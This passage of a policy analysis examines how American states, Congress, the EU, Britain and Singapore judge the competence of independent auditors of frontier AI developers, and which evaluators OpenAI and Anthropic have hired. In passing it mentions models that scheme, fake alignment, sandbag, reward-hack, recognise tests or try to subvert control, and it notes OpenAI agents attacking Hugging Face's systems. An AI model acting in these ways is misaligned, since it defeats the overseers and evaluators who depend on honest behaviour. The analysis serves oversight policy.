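Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, but the bill does not create or name a body to assess this. The developer makes the first judgement when it chooses a firm. The state may review the firm's competence later, presumably after something has gone wrong.

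The auditor must determine whether the developer complied with the act. Its report must disclose who did the audit and any conflicts of interest.

An auditor can competently assess compliance with the act without determining whether the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer's published safety policy requires stronger protection against theft once a model can complete half of a set of biology tasks. The auditor can check that staff ran the tasks, that the model scored 43%, and that the policy therefore required no additional protection. A biologist might object that a model scoring 43% is already dangerous, or that better prompting would have raised the score to 60%. An auditor whose expertise is in compliance could miss both objections and still correctly assess whether the developer complied with the act.

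The phrase "demonstrated competence" could mean either kind of skill, so an auditor could meet it with ten years of compliance audits or with a record of finding planted flaws in models. A developer that wants an easy audit has a reason to prefer the first reading. Illinois could discourage this with little extra work by asking the auditor to state in its report, for each conclusion, what it relied on as proof of its competence.

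California's criteria and the first Illinois audits are due on the same date. Illinois developers will probably be interviewing auditors in 2027, and they cannot count on California to have designated any by then. Once California has a list, though, a developer in Illinois could cite an auditor's designation as evidence of competence, and California's judgement could end up being used in both states.

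Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 provides for a study of the subject and does not set up a working scheme.

### Federal proposals

No federal law specifies who may audit a frontier developer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and Illinois provisions could remain in force.

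The SAFE AI Act, one of the three, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would partly avoid the accreditation problem, because the government would hire the evaluators itself and could dismiss them. But the government would still have to know whom to hire and notice when its own staff fell behind. The July incident showed that even a well-regarded state institute can fail to notice this.

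Anthropic wants Congress to act quickly. Its June 2026 proposal, quoted by the committee that analysed SB 813, would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. In an accompanying essay, Amodei asks for tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

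Six months is much less than the roughly three years it takes to develop a new ISO standard. If Congress adopted that deadline, a regulator would have to begin with provisional criteria, or developers would decide for themselves what "qualified" meant. Few organisations would be qualified in all four areas, so a useful law would let a developer use several evaluators and require each to name the areas in which it had shown competence.

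### The EU's list of qualifications

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the most concrete description of a qualified evaluator. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those that sign agree to have external evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They also have to agree to protect confidential information. For the members of any evaluation team, the code gives examples of what can count as expertise:

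- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published, peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation for that risk;
- three years of applied work in a directly relevant field, or transferable experience if the field is new.

An assessor could check any of these in an afternoon, but none of them expires. A researcher who designed a widely used hacking test in 2024 would still meet the second description in 2030, even if every model had scored 100% on the test for years. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone understands viruses, but almost no evidence that she can elicit a new model's knowledge of them. The code partly makes up for this by requiring evaluations to be at least state of the art, but the developer is again the first to judge whether they are.

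The code also lets a developer go ahead without a qualified external evaluator if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The EU's rule for banks, which allows a partly qualified tester under a financial authority's scrutiny, would suit AI better. Testing by a capable outsider who lacks one qualification will usually reveal more than no outside testing.

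### Britain starts with people, Singapore with testers

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favoured working towards professional certification or registration of individuals, rather than beginning with accreditation. It planned to bring together a group of organisations that would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance.

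The main reason was that an accreditation body needs a standard to assess firms against, and standards for AI assurance were still immature. Accreditation based on a poor standard could give customers confidence in poor work.

This order has an advantage in a field where so much depends on a few engineers, because certifying the engineer may reveal more than inspecting the firm's procedures. But someone would still have to set the examination, and its material on elicitation would go out of date as quickly as it would in an accreditation. An organisation also has to manage some problems itself, whatever certificates its staff hold. In the July incident, these included a missing live monitor and an old decision about internet access.

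Singapore is pursuing accreditation for AI testers. If its assessors work to ISO/IEC 17025, other countries would have a familiar basis for recognising the results. They could also see whether accreditation can begin before the standards are mature, if Singapore publishes what its assessors found and which methods they had to drop.

### The White House accord

All of these laws will be overtaken by a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

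1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems get fixed.

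Banks and large public companies use a similar arrangement, in which each layer checks the one before. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories had not set any dates until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists the results:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
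|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Set out a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will check, which makes it hard to match the auditor to the job. For instance, a firm hired in December for its experience with security controls may be unable to assess standards that turn out to depend on detecting deception during training. An auditor hired early might also help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

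The auditor's task seems to have shifted. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will hire one "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls means periodically examining the company, while monitoring safety suggests watching its models continuously. The two tasks require skills that overlap only in part, and neither document gives a company a reason to check that its auditor has both sets.

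Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, disclosed methods and independent quality reviews for assessors. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could agree on these requirements there. If they do, the companies will be setting the qualifications for their own auditors about a year before California has to publish any.

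### Who has been hired

OpenAI and Anthropic had named outside evaluators before the December meeting.

| Company | Evaluator | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or control |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review of the company's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | METR | Search of a training run for missed misbehaviour |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of models' inner workings |
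| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, with published results |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Biological risks |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Testing of models, alignment and safeguards |

Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer. Hugging Face has some obvious qualifications, since it runs a large technical platform and has experienced an AI attack. But nobody outside Anthropic and Hugging Face would have to approve the choice.

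Anthropic and OpenAI have each written down what they look for in evaluators. Anthropic's definition of expertise includes understanding how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model pretends to be aligned. This is a better criterion than years of experience, but the definition leaves open how an evaluator would prove that understanding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds protocols for settling disputes, interviewing employees and disclosing conflicts. A developer needs rules like these to run a pilot, but they mostly govern how assessors behave after the company has chosen them.

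The agreements are short enough that both projects could finish before any American state has published a criterion for evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week project on the company's premises. If it had begun that day, it would have ended on 25 December, before the deadline for hiring an auditor. Apollo's four-month project would run until about mid-March 2027.

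Whether these agreements fulfil the accord is debatable. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling it, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But he objects that the pilot falls short of a different promise, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman made in September, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from other safety researchers.

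The accord's controls are supposed to cover biological and chemical threats, but Apollo is looking for subversion and Transluce for failures to measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Their skill in those areas doesn't show that they can judge whether OpenAI's protections against bioweapons work. Anthropic does have a biology specialist, SecureBio. A company can meet a pledge to hire "an external auditor" whether it has covered every risk or only one very well.

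Having worked with a developer before is another informal qualification. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the pilot builds on several earlier projects with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming. OpenAI had therefore seen Apollo's work first-hand, which may be better evidence of competence than any certificate now available. But only OpenAI has this evidence, and a new evaluator cannot provide it without first being chosen.

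Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. By the time California's registration requirement takes effect, Accenture could have spent more than two years training people to its own definition of competence. A regulator would then find it awkward to decide that the training had covered the wrong skills.

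### Is it too early to accredit evaluators?

The California Chamber of Commerce has argued that accreditation is premature, mainly because there are no agreed standards. If experts don't know how to test a model that recognises tests, a state agency can't know who does it well, and any criteria it writes now may reward the wrong skills.

Anthropic took a similar view in 2024. It expected that the law would eventually require third-party tests, but on the details it wrote that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 it was asking for binding requirements, because it thought the risks had arrived. The science had improved by then, but not enough to remove the doubt about which tests would be appropriate or effective, since the auditors in the sandbagging game had done worse than chance.

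Early criteria could also entrench established firms. An agency in a hurry will tend to ask for things it can count, such as years in business, insurance, professional certificates and completed audits. Large accounting and consulting firms have all of these, but a small new group of researchers with a better way of reading models' internal activity may have none. If the criteria exclude the group, the agency will not find out what it missed, because it will have no reports from the group to compare with the others.

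Official recognition can also do harm by making people trust evaluators too much. A careful reader today knows that nobody has vetted an AI evaluator and so examines its report, but once the state designates evaluators, that reader may check only for the state's approval. SB 813 increases this risk by making some audits relevant in court, even though it requires the agency to publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI model.

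The main reply is that the audits will happen anyway. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and investors and customers are already reading the results. If agencies waited for mature standards, each developer would decide who is competent, using criteria that it wrote and can change. An agency's early criteria might be wrong, but they would be public, and somebody other than the developer would apply them.

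Auditors have a commercial version of this reply. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Suppose staff time costs $10,000 a week. A thorough audit that takes forty weeks then costs $400,000, and a superficial one that takes eight costs $80,000. If both satisfy the same pledge and customers can't tell the reports apart, the careful firm has to do less work, lose money or lose the contract. The damage may be hard to reverse, because the firm's best staff will leave for jobs in which their skills matter.

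The auditor's essay and Desai's both come from people who sell assurance, and entry requirements would protect their firms from cheap competitors, including good ones. Developers' choices so far also count against the argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic picked some of the most respected evaluators in the field when no law required it. But those two companies have staked part of their reputations on safety, and they use so few evaluators that interested readers can know them by name. Neither condition is likely to hold when every large developer needs an auditor every year.

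The objection that standards are immature applies most strongly to a fixed list of tests, which none of the laws contains. It is also a good argument against accrediting anyone to declare a model aligned. It is a weak argument against assessing skills that experts already know how to check, such as keeping a model contained, calculating uncertainty, protecting a developer's secrets and keeping records that others can follow. Evaluators who start work in January 2027 will need those skills as much as those who start in 2030.

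Anthropic said in its 2024 statement that the way to learn what works is to build a prototype and gather evidence, which is another answer to the Chamber. A state could do this with provisional designations that last a year and cover one kind of test. The ISO/IEC 42006 rules made a similar temporary allowance when almost nobody had the required auditing experience. California dropped the pilot programmes from SB 813, but the agency may consult AI auditors while it writes its criteria. It could ask the firms hired under the accord to try the draft criteria in 2027 on work they are already doing, and to report which requirements a weak evaluator could have met.
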